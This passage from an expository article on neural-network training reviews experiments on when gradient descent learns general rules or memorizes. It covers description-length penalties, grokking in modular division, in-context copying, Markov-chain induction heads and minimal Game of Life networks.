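| Random | both costs, plain SGD | 2,440,000 | 158,000 | 49.6% |
| Set by hand | both costs | 870 | 0 | 100% |

The hand-set weights give a total about 3,000 times smaller than either optimizer reached from random weights. The short solution therefore scores far better under the objective, but neither optimizer came close to it. Sending the 100,000 labels with no model would take about 100,000 bits, and using the network that Adam found makes the message 28 times longer.

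To look for the cause, Shaw and colleagues trained a tiny network to copy four binary digits. Weights set by hand gave a total of 99 bits, while the best run from random weights gave 337. The prior had several narrow peaks in the hand-set network, but during training it collapsed into one broad hump, which can't describe clustered weights in few bits. When the penalty on parameter bits had a coefficient of 1 from the start, the network stored less than 3 bits and got 54% of answers right, much like the useless network of 1993.

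Their analysis of simpler codes considers a transformer that runs a program of z bits stored in a learned prompt. If the code rounds the weights, leaves out the unused part of the prompt and counts weights shared between layers only once, the description length of the parameters is at most z plus the logarithm of the maximum prompt length, up to a constant. Without those three features, the bound grows with the size of the whole network, however short the program is, so a practical code would need them.

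A cruder approximation is to charge only for the number of weights that are not zero. Barth and von Petersenn (2025), in *Efficient compression of neural networks and datasets*, compare several smooth versions of this count. In one, a weight w contributes

1 − e^(−β|w|)

With β = 10, a weight of 0.01 counts as about 0.1, a weight of 0.5 as 0.99 and a weight of 5 as 1. The penalty pushes small weights to zero but, unlike weight decay, hardly affects large ones. Another version applies L1 until the set of nonzero weights stops changing, then removes the penalty so that those weights can grow back.

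They used these methods on a transformer with 308 million weights and compared it with unpenalized transformers of three sizes. This is close to a direct comparison between a penalty on network size and a cap on it. The table gives the total length of the two-part message, in megabytes, for three amounts of Wikipedia text. The last column shows the best of their penalized networks.

| Text | 308 million weights, no penalty | 25 million, no penalty | 4 million, no penalty | 308 million, penalized |
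|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1,270 | 146 | 70 | 61 |
| 1,232 | 1,410 | 306 | 254 | 214 |
| 6,160 | 2,060 | 1,080 | 1,130 | 971 |

The penalized network gave a message 10% to 16% shorter than the better of the two small networks. A network with a fixed size between 4 and 25 million might close some of that gap. But Barth and von Petersenn report that small networks did worse than penalized ones with the same number of surviving weights. They attribute this to the larger space in which the penalized network trains, which would mean that starting large makes good solutions easier to find. That advantage in optimization does not require the final network to contain more general rules.

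In a more controlled experiment, a larger network was trained on data generated by a very small one. Penalizing the larger network's size lowered its test loss substantially when data was scarce. Test loss was lowest at a size slightly above the one that gave the shortest total message. These results support a link between compression and generalization, but the paper acknowledges that counting non-zero weights doesn't account for symmetries and algorithmic patterns in them.

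CompressARC is an example of gradient descent succeeding with a description-length objective. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) applied it to ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. CompressARC starts with random weights for every puzzle and trains only on that puzzle, without its answer. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles.

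The network has 76,000 parameters. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single consumer graphics card, and its loss is that of a variational autoencoder with an added penalty on the decoder. A variational autoencoder represents data by noisy internal values, and its loss penalizes the information in them, much as Hinton and van Camp penalized the information in noisy weights. The decoder turns the internal values back into a grid. Minimizing this loss replaces a search through possible programs.

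The network's size is unlikely to force it to generalize, because its weights could store most puzzles several times over. At 2 bits per parameter, they could hold about 150,000 bits, while the largest possible grid, 30 by 30 in ten colours, takes about 3,000. The explicit description-length penalty is a more likely cause, although the score alone doesn't separate its effect from that of the network's design.

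## Whether limited capacity makes gradient descent find general rules

The argument that capacity limits produce general rules has three premises. The first is that the table of training answers does not fit in the weights. The second is that nothing else that fits has a lower loss than a general rule. The third is that gradient descent can get from random weights to that rule. If all three hold, training on prediction loss should produce a compact algorithm even without a penalty on description length.

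Morris and colleagues found that generalization on text increased once the data exceeded the model's capacity. This is consistent with this argument but can't show that the shortage of space caused the increase. Two other kinds of experiment are more informative. A shortage of space can't be the reason networks generalize if they do so while they still have plenty of room for the table, and it isn't enough to make them generalize if networks with room only for the rule usually fail to learn it.

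### Copying a label or remembering it

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, designed a task that a network can solve in two ways. They generated K items, each a random list of 63 numbers, and gave each item a random label of +1 or −1. The network sees 100 items with their labels, followed by one of the same items without its label, and has to supply the missing label. It can either store the labels of all K items in its weights or find the matching item in its input and copy the label. Copying also works for items the network did not see in training. It is a form of in-context learning, which means using new information in the input without changing the weights.

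Two tests distinguish the solutions. One uses new items to test copying, since the network can't have stored their labels. The other uses familiar items with no match in the input to test memory.

The network was a transformer with one attention layer followed by a small feed-forward network. It memorized when K was well below 10,000 and copied when K was well above it. The change was sharp. Near the threshold, some random initializations led to copying and others to memorizing, and few runs fell in between.

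The network probably still had space left at about 10,000 items. Each label takes only one bit, and the feed-forward part has at least 290,000 weights. Even at 1 bit per weight, it could hold nearly thirty times as many labels.

Nguyen and Reddy explain the threshold as a race. In their account, the feed-forward part memorizes, the attention layer copies, and the network adds up the logits from the two. They reduce the copying circuit to two adjustable numbers: β, which sets how strongly the last item attends to its match, and w, which sets how much the copied label affects the answer. Early in training, these change at the rates

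dw/dt = (c/N)(e^β − kw)

dβ/dt = (c/N) · w · e^β

where N is the number of labelled items in the input and k is a number between 0 and 1. The important quantity is c, the average probability that the memorizing circuit gives to the wrong label. It starts at 1/2. By the time it has fallen to 1%, the copying circuit learns about fifty times more slowly, because there is little loss left for it to remove.

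Let t be the time the copying circuit would take to form if the other circuit never memorized anything. Then copying emerges only if

t < 2∫c dt

where the integral runs over the whole of training. The right-hand side is a count of training steps in which each step has a weight of 2c. A step counts fully at the start and hardly at all once the network has memorized nearly everything. If the network can memorize the whole table, the total is finite, and copying has to form before it runs out. If the table doesn't fit, c never reaches zero, the total grows without limit, and copying always forms eventually.

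The second case is a precise version of the capacity argument, which is valid within this model but doesn't describe the network that Nguyen and Reddy trained. They measured c in separate runs of the memorizing circuit with 500 to 50,000 items, and c always fell fast enough for the total to be finite. The total grew roughly as K^0.7, so ten times as many items took about five times as long to memorize. The time to learn copying does not grow with K, so the network learns copying first once K is large enough.

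If the race sets the threshold, the threshold should also depend on the length of the input. The time needed to learn copying grows in proportion to the input length N, so the threshold should rise as N^(1/0.7), or about N^1.43. In the full transformer, the measured exponent was 1.41. Doubling the number of items in the input therefore raises the threshold about 2.7 times, which is hard to reconcile with a storage limit because the network has the same weights and the same room for a table.

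Nguyen and Reddy accept that capacity may determine the switch in other architectures. They also point out that uneven data can have the same effect as a storage limit. If most items are very rare, the network keeps encountering labels it hasn't memorized, so c stays above zero for a long time even if the network has room for every label.

### Memorization slows before space runs out

Unlike the copying task, where the general solution is to read the answer from the input, modular division requires a network to store the rule itself in its weights. As calculated earlier, a network needs about 55,000 parameters to store half of all division answers modulo 113, at Song and Ye's estimate of 0.785 bits per parameter. If networks generalized only because they couldn't store these answers, networks above this size should memorize first and generalize later, which is called grokking, and smaller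 ones should generalize at once.

To find when the change actually occurs, Song and Ye measured two times for each network size and each prime modulus p. The generalization time, T_gen, is the number of epochs a network needs to reach 99% accuracy on held-out division problems. The memorization time, T_mem, is the number of epochs a network of the same size needs to reach 99% training accuracy on random labels with the same total information as the division answers. They hypothesize that a network shows no delay when T_gen is shorter than T_mem, even if it has enough capacity to memorize the table.

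They trained each network ten times on division and recorded the delay between fitting the training problems and solving the held-out ones. They defined the onset of grokking as the smallest network size at which all ten runs had a delay.

Networks with ample room for the table often had no delay. For example, when p = 107, storing the table takes about 49,000 parameters, yet a network with 137,000 parameters generalized without delay in at least one of its ten runs.

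Capacity still matters here, because it affects how quickly a network can memorize. Let f be the fraction of the network's estimated capacity that the table would use. Over the range they measured, from about 2% to 51%, memorization time was close to

T_mem ≈ 12 · e^(11.1f) epochs

That is about 37 epochs when the table would take up a tenth of the capacity, 190 at a quarter and 3,100 at a half. A network with twice the capacity the table needs can therefore store it, but this takes thousands of epochs, and the network may learn the rule in the meantime. Adding parameters speeds up memorization, and with enough of them the network memorizes the table before it learns the rule.

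Across the ten primes from 97 to 139, the size at which the two times were equal (the crossing point) had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the observed onset. This correlation alone is limited evidence, because larger primes have larger tables and many quantities that rise with p would rank the onsets well. Stronger evidence is that adding the crossing point improved predictions based on the prime and predictions based on table size. Adding the prime to a prediction based on the crossing point made no detectable difference.

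The predicted crossing point was consistently too high, though, with grokking beginning at a size about 32% below it. One possible reason is that Song and Ye measured memorization using training accuracy calculated while dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network, was active. With dropout off, memorization appeared 2 to 14 times faster. Using those times would move the predicted crossing point towards smaller networks, as needed, but possibly too far. The prediction and the outcome are also not fully independent, since T_gen and the delay both come from the accuracy records of the same division runs.

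Song and Ye then fitted formulas to both times and extrapolated them to larger primes. A larger prime gives more training problems, which makes the table slower to memorize. According to the fitted formulas, it also makes the rule slightly faster to learn at a given network size. Above p ≈ 168 (95% interval 149 to 193), the formulas predict that generalization is faster than memorization at every network size, so no network should grok consistently.

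The prediction was roughly right. There were five exceptions above the limit, at p = 173, 181 and 191. At 193, 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried had a delay in all ten runs. For p = 199, the largest network had about 10 million parameters, roughly fifty times what the table would need. Of the 190 runs at this prime, across all sizes, 157 had no delay, 30 had one and 3 were unresolved. So even a great deal of spare capacity did not make memorization reliably come first. ("Consistent" is a strict standard, and it depends on the number of runs. Counting only five runs per network would have changed the classification of 76 of the 1,736 combinations of prime and size.)

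The main experiments used strong weight decay, which can itself favour the rule over the table. When Song and Ye repeated the comparison on six primes without weight decay, they could identify both the crossing point and the onset for only two, so it is unclear how well the race explains training without this penalty. They also stopped each division run once both accuracies reached 99%. The experiments therefore show which solution came first, but not whether the rule would have lasted.

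The smallest successful networks provide some support for the capacity argument. For several primes, including 113 and 139, the smallest networks to solve nearly all the training and test problems had slightly fewer parameters than the table was estimated to need. Taken at face value, this means the networks had room for the rule but not the table, and gradient descent found the rule. But the margin is small, the 0.785 figure came from networks with at most about 21,000 parameters, and a measured capacity is only a lower bound on what a network could store. The result also suggests that the rule, as these networks learned it, isn't very compact. If it took far fewer weights than the table and were easy to find, much smaller networks should have succeeded.

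### Which solution lasts

A network that generalizes first may still memorize later. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) followed this process by training two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Before training, they fixed K chains, each with ten states and its own randomly drawn table of transition probabilities. Each training sequence came from one of these chains.

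The general solution is to find earlier occurrences of the current state in the sequence and count which states followed. This works for any chain, including new ones. The network does this with an induction head, a circuit that uses two attention layers. At each position, the first layer records the preceding state. The second layer finds the positions that follow an earlier occurrence of the current state and averages the states there.

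The memorizing solution stores all K probability tables in the weights. The network identifies which chain the sequence comes from and uses that chain's table.

On the training chains, memorizing gives better predictions than the general solution of counting transitions, especially early in a sequence. After 20 symbols, each of the ten states has occurred only about twice, so counting gives a very rough estimate of what follows the current state. But all 20 symbols help to identify the chain, and choosing among 64 known chains takes only 6 bits of evidence. A network with enough capacity to store the chains can therefore lower its loss by switching from counting to memorizing, even with no penalty on the weights.

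Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in the number of chains:

| Number of training chains | What the network learns first | After long training |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Memorized chains | Memorized chains |
| About 94 to 7,000 | General solution | Memorized chains |
| Above about 7,000 | General solution | General solution (extrapolated) |

(In every case, the network begins by predicting from the overall frequency of each state in the sequence. The table leaves out this early stage.)

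The lower threshold also depends on whether the network forms an induction head or memorizes the chains first. The induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, but memorization takes longer when there are more of them. Once one circuit predicts better than the other, the network relies on it more, and the other receives a weaker gradient.

Two interventions support this explanation. In one, the researchers weakened the gradient on the part of the attention that the induction head needs, and the threshold roughly doubled. In the other, they sped up memorization by giving the final feed-forward layer the identity of the chain, and the threshold rose about tenfold. The first is the stronger evidence because it didn't change the architecture or the network's computation, so the network's capacity stayed the same.

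Between the thresholds, the network generalizes to new chains for a while and then loses that ability as it memorizes the training chains. The time until this happens grows roughly as

1/(7,000 − K)²

According to this formula, the change takes four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 36 times as long with 6,000. At 7,000 the time becomes infinite, so the general solution should last indefinitely.

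The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, since no finite run can show that a network will never memorize. A separate extrapolation from the fraction of chains that networks memorized gives about 5,000. Both estimates are based on four random starts. Gibson and colleagues say only that the upper threshold is "likely" due to a limit on what the network can represent.

To find the bottleneck, they built a simplified network containing only the memorizing circuit. An encoder processes each pair of neighbouring states, and the network averages the results into a single list of numbers, called a task vector, which identifies the chain. A decoder then combines the task vector with the current state to predict the next state. Adding a second hidden layer to the encoder hardly changed the threshold, but removing a hidden layer from the decoder lowered it by a factor of ten. The threshold also rose roughly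 exponentially with the length of the task vector, up to a length of about 100.

Gibson and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is turning the task vector into the right probabilities. This limit differs from a shortage of bits, but the experiment doesn't fully separate the two, because removing a layer from the decoder also removes weights that could store probabilities. Storage could well be part of the problem, since 7,000 chains with 90 independent probabilities each have 630,000 in total, while a two-layer transformer of this width with the usual proportions has only about 100,000 weights.

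The simplified network, which can't form an induction head, also matches the capacity argument most closely. With few chains, it memorizes them even if the task vector is long enough to hold all the transition statistics. With a very large number of chains, it comes close to the best general predictions if the task vector can hold about 100 numbers, but falls short if the vector is much shorter. This fits the earlier point that tight limits can exclude the general rule along with the table.

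Even this example does not isolate the effect of capacity. The supply of chains is practically unlimited, so the network rarely sees the same one twice, and a learner with infinite storage would also gain little from memorizing them. A cleaner test would keep the chains and training schedule fixed and change only the size of the decoder. The experiments on decoder depth partly do this, and they show that memorizing stops helping at a much smaller number of chains when the decoder is weaker.

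In Nguyen and Reddy's task, copying and memorization can each bring the training loss close to zero, so the loss can't determine which solution lasts. Once the network has learned to copy, memorization slows sharply but doesn't stop. When Nguyen and Reddy penalized the attention weights more heavily than the feed-forward weights, copying accuracy gradually fell to chance as the network memorized the labels. Their theory predicts that without a penalty on w, the ability to copy remains. So the weight penalty removed the general solution here, the opposite of its effect in grokking.

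### Small biases that lead to the general solution

Even when a network has the right capacity, whether gradient descent finds the general solution can depend on incidental features of the data. In Nguyen and Reddy's ordinary sequences, chance usually makes one label slightly more common than the other among the 100 items, and the missing label is a little more likely to be the common one. Attending evenly to all the labels therefore improves the predictions slightly, which pushes w in the direction that copying requires.

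They tested how much this bias mattered by giving every training input exactly 50 labels of each kind. The copying rule still worked perfectly, and the network and the memorization task were the same size as before, but many more runs failed to learn copying and the threshold in K rose greatly. Some runs ended in other, poorer solutions. So the theory's guarantee that copying will eventually form when the table doesn't fit also depends on the statistics of the data.

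Gibson and colleagues found something similar for the induction head. At the start of training, each of the two attention steps gives the network almost no benefit without the other, but two weak statistical biases push both steps in the right direction. One is that a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier. When the researchers removed this correlation in a simplified transformer, attention to the previous state grew more slowly at first, with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it.

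### A rule that fits in 25 weights

The most direct way to test whether gradient descent can find a rule is to train a network just large enough to implement it. Researchers have done this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes or stays alive, a cell with two live neighbours keeps its state, and all others die or stay dead.

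Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, showed that a network with 25 weights can apply this rule perfectly. It is a convolutional network, which applies the same weights to every 3-by-3 patch of the grid. Let n be the number of live neighbours, and let s be 1 if the central cell is alive and 0 if it is dead. With the weights they chose by hand, the network computes

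a = max(0, n + s/10 − 3)

b = max(0, n + s − 2)

output = max(0, b − 10a)

A dead cell with three live neighbours gives a = 0 and b = 1, so the output is 1. With four live neighbours, a = 1 and b = 2, and the output is 0. A live cell with three neighbours gives a = 0.1 and b = 2, so the output is again 1. A final layer then pushes the output close to 0 or 1.

A table of answers for all 512 possible patches would take 512 bits, one per patch. At 3.6 bits per weight, if that rate applies to such a tiny network, 25 weights could hold only 90 bits. The first two premises therefore look secure: the table doesn't fit, and the rule fits and predicts perfectly.

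Springer and Kenyon trained the network on a million random boards, starting from random weights. Only 3 of 64 runs learned the rule. They also trained deeper networks to predict two or more steps ahead. No run at the minimal size succeeded, even though a network of that size can express the answer exactly.

Larger networks did better. With three times as many filters (small groups of weights that scan the grid), more than half the runs learned the one-step rule. Reaching that success rate for two steps took four times as many filters. For three to five steps, even networks with up to 24 times as many filters did not reliably learn the rule.

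Springer and Kenyon interpret this using the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network succeeds because it contains a small subnetwork with lucky starting weights. Tripling the filters gives far more than three chances of finding such a subnetwork, because the filters can be combined in different ways. A network with six 3-by-3 filters and three filters in the next layer contains 45 different minimal networks. With only three separate attempts, each with a 4.7% chance, at least one would succeed only about 13% of the time.

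Training the minimal network was also sensitive to changes in a single weight. The researchers took starting weights that had led to success, flipped the sign of one, and trained again. About 20% of these runs failed. When they flipped one sign in networks that had already learned the rule, about 90% failed to recover it. A tight size limit may leave the rule as the best solution but make it much harder for training to find.

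### Training data and activation functions

The 25-weight network's low success rate depends partly on its training data. Springer and Kenyon raised it to 14% by training on boards where each cell had a 35% chance of being alive. Boards at about this density produce the most live cells at the next step, so the network presumably sees more of the cases that define the rule.

Bibin and Dereventsov (2024), in *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning*, replaced the random boards with a single hand-designed board of 64 by 64 cells. They included patterns that show the important cases and made the board symmetrical, since the rule depends on how many neighbours are alive, not on where they are. They trained minimal networks with ten optimizers, running each combination 100 times.

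For one step, the activation function, the nonlinear operation applied to each unit's output, mattered much more than the board. The original network used ReLU, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Bibin and Dereventsov also tried tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics* (Ahmed and Davis, 2026) compared ten activation functions in the minimal network, including SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero, and PReLU, which gives negative values a slope that the network can learn.

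These are success rates for minimal networks on the one-step rule. All the runs in the table used the Adam optimizer:

| Experiment | Activation function | Training boards | Trainable parameters | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and Kenyon | ReLU | random, mixed densities | 25 | 4.7% |
| Springer and Kenyon | ReLU | random, 35% alive | 25 | 14% |
| Bibin and Dereventsov | ReLU | random, 38% alive | 23 | 24% |
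| Bibin and Dereventsov | ReLU | one designed board | 23 | 25% |
| Bibin and Dereventsov | tanh | random, 38% alive | 23 | 89% |
| Bibin and Dereventsov | tanh | one designed board | 23 | 96% |
| Ahmed and Davis | ReLU | random, 50% alive | 25 | 0% |
| Ahmed and Davis | tanh | random, 50% alive | 25 | 0% |
| Ahmed and Davis | SiLU | random, 50% alive | 25 | 94% |
| Ahmed and Davis | PReLU, some other weights frozen | random, 50% alive | 23 | 100% |

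The 100% for PReLU is 128 successes in 128 runs. Ahmed and Davis got the same result with 29 trainable parameters and a quadratic activation function with learnable coefficients. They suggest that ReLU suits the rule badly because its output never falls as its input rises, while the Game of Life requires an output that is high for two or three neighbours and low for fewer or more. ReLU also gives a unit no gradient when its input is negative, which probably makes a bad starting point harder to escape.

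Ahmed and Davis ran the other functions in their comparison only 16 times each, so their 0% for ReLU is compatible with the original 4.7%. The two results for tanh, 89% and 0%, are much too far apart to be chance. The experiments used different final layers, loss functions, board densities and treatments of the board's edges. Bibin and Dereventsov also chose the best of seven learning rates for each combination, which makes their success rates somewhat optimistic. Success on this task therefore depends on the whole training setup, not just the activation function.

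For two steps, the designed board made a much larger difference, and sharing weights also helped. One version of the network used the same 23 weights for both steps, and another had separate weights for each step, 46 in all. With tanh and Adam, training on random boards succeeded in 44% of runs with shared weights and 15% with separate weights. The designed board raised these rates to 81% and 68%. The network with half as many weights was easier to train, even though adding filters, which increases the number of weights, had also made training easier. The network with shared weights needs to learn the rule only once, like the looped transformers described earlier.

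None of the combinations Bibin and Dereventsov tried succeeded for three or more steps. Gradient descent can reach a minimal rule far more often than the 2020 result suggested, but this may require careful choices by someone who already knows what the rule looks like.

### How far the three premises hold

In all three memorization experiments, the general solution appeared first while the network still had room for the table, because it was faster to learn. Explaining this order therefore doesn't require assuming that the table doesn't fit. Capacity still affects the order indirectly, since a network with little spare capacity memorizes more slowly. A table is also less likely to exceed a language model's capacity if it covers one skill rather than the whole training text. In a model with 8 billion parameters, a table of all products of two three-digit numbers would take up less than a thousandth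 of the capacity.

The premise that a general rule is then the best use of the weights mainly concerns which solution lasts. In the Markov-chain task, memorizing lowers the training loss until there are too many chains for the network to represent. Beyond that limit, replacing the general solution with memorization no longer lowers the loss. The evidence that the effect lasts is still extrapolated from small transformers. The premise fails if the general rule needs more weights than the network has.

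The weakest premise, as a general claim, is that gradient descent can reach the rule. The Game of Life networks were large enough to represent an exact rule but too small to store a lookup table, yet most runs failed under the original training setup. Better training data, different activation functions and shared weights allowed networks of about the same size or smaller to learn the same kind of rule. Limited capacity can rule out a table or make it slow to learn, but whether training then finds the rule depends on the path it takes from the starting weights.
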